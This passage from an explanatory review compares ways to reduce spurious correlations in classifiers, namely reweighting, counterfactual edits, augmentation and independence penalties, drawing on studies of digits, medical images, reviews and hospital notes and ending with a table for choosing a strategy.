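Reweighting only changes how much existing examples count, so it cannot produce an image with red noise and a label of 1 if the training data have none. Repainting the noise can produce one, so the result for entangled features does not apply to edits that fill the missing group. Schrouff and colleagues did not test these edits. The edits may also be hard to define outside a synthetic dataset. For example, a bear's fur colour can depend on both its species and its habitat, so it is unclear what colour the fur should be after an edit replaces the snow with grass.

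Adding an edited copy of every review also removes the side effect in the review example, because each combination of content and rating then appears equally often with and without the phrase. SPIRE does this when edits cannot change the label. Editing only enough reviews to make the four combinations of phrase and rating equal in size would leave some of the side effect. Among detailed reviews, 76% of those with the phrase would be helpful, compared with 72% of those without it. Equal group sizes are therefore a weaker goal than making the spurious feature independent of the label and the core features together.

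The warning about a second hidden feature also applies to label-preserving edits, because switching the phrase leaves any unnamed feature that correlates with the rating in place. Label-changing edits can balance unnamed features, as with the rewritten film reviews, but they are harder to use in causal tasks. A reader can tell whether a rewritten film review is positive, but nobody knows how many customers would have found a rewritten product review helpful, because that rating also depended on things outside the text.

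### Combining balancing with penalties

Instead of changing the data, one can penalise a model whose outputs depend on the spurious feature. Schrouff and colleagues tested such penalties with and without balancing, and the results differed by case:

- In the simple anti-causal case, adding a penalty to balanced data made little difference.
- With entangled features, a moderate penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy on balanced data.
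- With the second hidden feature, the penalty pushed worst-group accuracy down to chance, probably because the model came to rely entirely on the cross.
- In the causal case, the penalty worked better on the original data. Medium penalties on balanced data made accuracy less stable when the correlation changed, and the models were less accurate overall.

The invented reviews show why the last combination fails. In the original data, detailed reviews are equally common with and without the phrase, so a model can use the content and still give both sets the same average score. After reweighting, 42% of the reviews with the phrase are detailed, compared with 58% of those without it. A penalty for unequal average scores then discourages the model from using the content.

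In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about combining penalties with rebalancing. They trained networks on digits with thin or thick strokes, chest X-rays from men and women, and eye scans with or without an artificial image filter. The spurious feature matched the label in 95% of the training images. Each network split its internal features into one list for the label and another for the spurious feature, and most of the penalties were meant to make the two lists independent. To rebalance the data, they repeated images from the rare groups.

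The table shows the AUC for the main label when the correlation was reversed in testing, so only 5% of the images followed the training pattern.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Distance-correlation penalty and rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% |
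| Mutual-information penalty | 98% | 85% | 97% |
| Adversarial penalty and rebalancing | 96% | 72% | 92% |

Distance correlation and mutual information both measure the dependence between two variables, and are zero only when the variables are independent. The adversarial penalty instead trains one set of features so that a second classifier cannot recover the spurious feature from them.

Müller and Berens rate rebalancing with the distance-correlation penalty as the most consistent method. The combination clearly helped on the eye scans, although the result for rebalancing alone varied by 9 points between training runs. On the X-rays, it beat rebalancing alone by one point, which is well within the variation between runs. Rebalancing with the adversarial penalty did worse on the X-rays than rebalancing alone, so the benefit depends on which penalty is added.

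These results are consistent with the warning about causal tasks, because the images in this benchmark are anti-causal. A disease and a patient's sex both affect an X-ray. If the two labels agree in 95% of the images, two accurate lists must be correlated, so penalizing that correlation conflicts with accuracy. Rebalancing removes this conflict by making the labels independent, whereas in the causal task it creates a conflict that the original data did not have. A penalty is safest when the core features do not have the penalized relationship in the training data.

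This does not explain every result, since the mutual-information penalty worked without rebalancing. But the penalty took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

A penalty can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Müller and Berens tested one based on *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two distributions, and it separated the features poorly. They suggest that it may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. But their formula does not enforce independence, because it is zero whenever the two lists of features have the same distribution, even if the lists are identical. Schrouff and colleagues instead use MMD to compare the model's outputs for different values of the spurious feature.

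### Augmentation as an intervention

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) treats edits as approximate interventions. Its main example is a classifier for hospital notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see particular caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can predict the diagnosis.

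If every note were available as each caregiver would have written it, style would be independent of the patient's condition. Feder and colleagues show that the best classifier for this data also has the highest worst-case accuracy across all possible links between caregivers and conditions. They use an anti-causal diagram and assume that each note contains all the relevant information in a form that style does not alter.

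With unlimited data, reweighting would lead to the same classifier. The difference appears with a limited number of examples, N. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the theory bounds the extra error by

√(D/N) for reweighting and √(1/N) + edit error for augmentation.

D should be the average squared weight of the training examples. For two equal classes and a binary feature that matches the label 90% of the time, D is about 2.8. At 99% it is about 25, so 10,000 reweighted examples are worth only about 400 balanced ones. (The paper's formula for D has the two distributions the other way round. It would never exceed 2 here, even if two groups were empty and reweighting was impossible.)

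The edit error measures how much the edited notes differ from what the caregivers would have written. More data does not reduce this error unless the edits also improve. The bounds therefore favour editing when the correlation is strong and data are scarce, and reweighting when even the rare groups have plenty of examples. They are upper limits on the error, so they do not prove which method will perform better on a given dataset.

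In simulations, Feder and colleagues deliberately made edits that moved the spurious feature only part of the way to its new value. Reweighting was the better choice only when the edits were very poor. But this test was lenient because the faulty edits never damaged the core features.

Another task was to predict restaurant ratings from short reviews, using a training set in which mentions of food correlated with the rating. The table shows accuracy on the original dataset and on a version where this correlation differs between training and testing.

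| Training method | Original dataset | Correlation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
| Extra reviews from a language model | 80% | 62% |
| One rewrite in the style of a matched review | 84% | 70% |
| CATO, the full method | 84% | 75% |

For each review, CATO (Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization) finds others with similar ratings but a different value of the spurious feature, and uses them to guide a language model's rewrites. It beat reweighting by 7 points when the correlation changed. Extra reviews written without this guidance lowered accuracy on both versions of the dataset.

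Akbar and colleagues prove a matching result for causal tasks in which a hidden cause affects both the inputs and the outcome. In a linear model with unlimited data, label-preserving augmentation never makes the estimate of the inputs' effect worse, even if the edits miss the spurious features. They therefore advise using such edits generously, since some may change a spurious feature that nobody has identified.

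The experiments kept the augmented dataset the same size as the original, so the gains did not come from more examples. On coloured digits, small random changes to properties such as hue, brightness and position improved accuracy when the link between colour and label reversed. But the guarantee holds only for edits that preserve the label exactly. It does not cover text that a language model writes from scratch, or incomplete label-changing edits, which can do harm.

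### Comparisons across datasets

Broad comparisons also suggest that no method works best on every problem. *Change Is Hard* (2023) introduced an early one, SubpopBench, which tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. The methods helped with some kinds of shift between training and test data but not with others.

More recent comparisons cover fewer kinds of data in greater depth. Müller and Berens use digits and medical images. Delzer and Bender also use only images, and their comparison favoured a counterfactual method that Bender had helped to develop.

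Delzer and Bender's study also shows how hard it is to choose a method in practice. All the methods they compared, except counterfactual augmentation, require information about which group each example belongs to. They therefore ran those methods once with the true groups and once with groups from SpRAy, a tool that clusters maps of the image regions a model relies on. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. The validation data also had too few minority examples to compare methods or settings reliably.

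The 2026 paper *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* offers a theory of why results vary between benchmarks. It argues that simple spurious features whose correlation changes sharply, as in coloured digits or Waterbirds, favour methods that use group information. Subtle changes spread over many features fit the theory's conditions less well.

Dataset size also matters. On coloured digits with 500 training images, a model trained the ordinary way was 13 points less accurate than one given the digits in grey. With 2,000 images, the gap was 3 points. A method that helps on a small dataset may therefore add little on a larger one.

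### Candidates for a single strategy

Plumb and colleagues hoped for one strategy that would work in every setting. The most promising candidate is a shared goal of making the spurious feature independent of the label and the core features together. This goal applies to both causal and anti-causal tasks, whether the spurious feature is a background, a phrase or a caregiver's style. The edits needed to reach it depend on the kind of data. Comparisons between chatbot answers, for instance, may need pairs labelled as ties. Someone also has to name the spurious feature or, for label-changing edits, know which features are core.

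Another option is to edit a network's internal features, as SPIRE-R does, but the evidence for this is mixed. In one comparison, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) found that a method of this kind, A-ClArC, made models rely less on spurious patterns but lowered accuracy on images both with and without those patterns. The paper proposes a competing method, so this is not an independent test.

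Feder and colleagues had more success with the hospital notes. They start from the numerical summary of a patient's earlier note and add the change between the earlier and later notes of a similar patient who had the same first caregiver but a different one at discharge. On notes from other hospitals, this raised precision in identifying medical conditions by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8. The method needs records of the same patients over time, and it assumes that a change of caregiver affects similar patients' notes in the same way.

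Generative models make editing easier, but they don't determine what an edit should change. Feder and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who usually sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model that imitates this caregiver's notes might add false blood pressure readings to another patient's note because it treats a medical fact as part of the caregiver's style. Giving the model the patient's actual measurements reduces this risk. In the restaurant experiment, careful matching turned a loss of 2 points into a gain of 11.

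### Choosing a strategy for a particular problem

When nobody knows the causal diagram, experiments can narrow down the possibilities. Schrouff and colleagues tried this with a classifier that detects blond hair in celebrity photos, where the label correlates with gender. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%.

Schrouff and colleagues first started from a network already trained on a large set of photos. Worst-group accuracy rose to 72.6%, but the difference in error rates between genders hardly changed, so poor internal features were probably not the main problem. They then trained on the original data with a penalty, which almost eliminated the difference between genders but reduced worst-group accuracy to 14.6%. For one of the two labels, the model was about equally bad for both genders. They take this as a sign of another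 spurious feature, which is plausible but hard to confirm without finding the feature.

The table matches properties of a problem with the strategy that the evidence favours. Where several rows apply, their limits apply together.

| Property of the problem | Strategy to try first | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| The spurious feature only weakly predicts the label | Ordinary training, with accuracy checked in each group | Müller and Berens found no substantial gains on digits until the feature matched the label more than 85% of the time; gains began earlier on X-rays |
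| Anti-causal task, one known feature, enough examples in every group | Subsampling or reweighting | Worked well on digits in the tests by Schrouff and colleagues |
| Anti-causal task, one known feature, a very small group | Label-preserving edits | Supported by the theory and restaurant reviews of Feder and colleagues; the edits must leave core features alone |
| Causal task | A penalty on the original data, or label-preserving edits to every example | Penalties worked on Amazon reviews; support for edits comes mainly from the linear theory of Akbar and colleagues |
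| Several spurious features, some of them unnamed | Varied label-changing edits | Worked on film reviews; requires knowing the new label, and narrow edits can do harm |
| Some combinations of label and feature never occur | Edits that create them, or balancing with a penalty | A penalty helped with entangled digits; edits are untested in that experiment |
| The feature is known but hard to edit in the input | Rebalancing, then a penalty that separates internal features | Helped on eye scans but added almost nothing on X-rays |
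| The label is a number | Label-preserving edits, or label-changing edits with a known effect | Reliable for rotated digits; a biased estimate of the effect creates a new spurious pattern |
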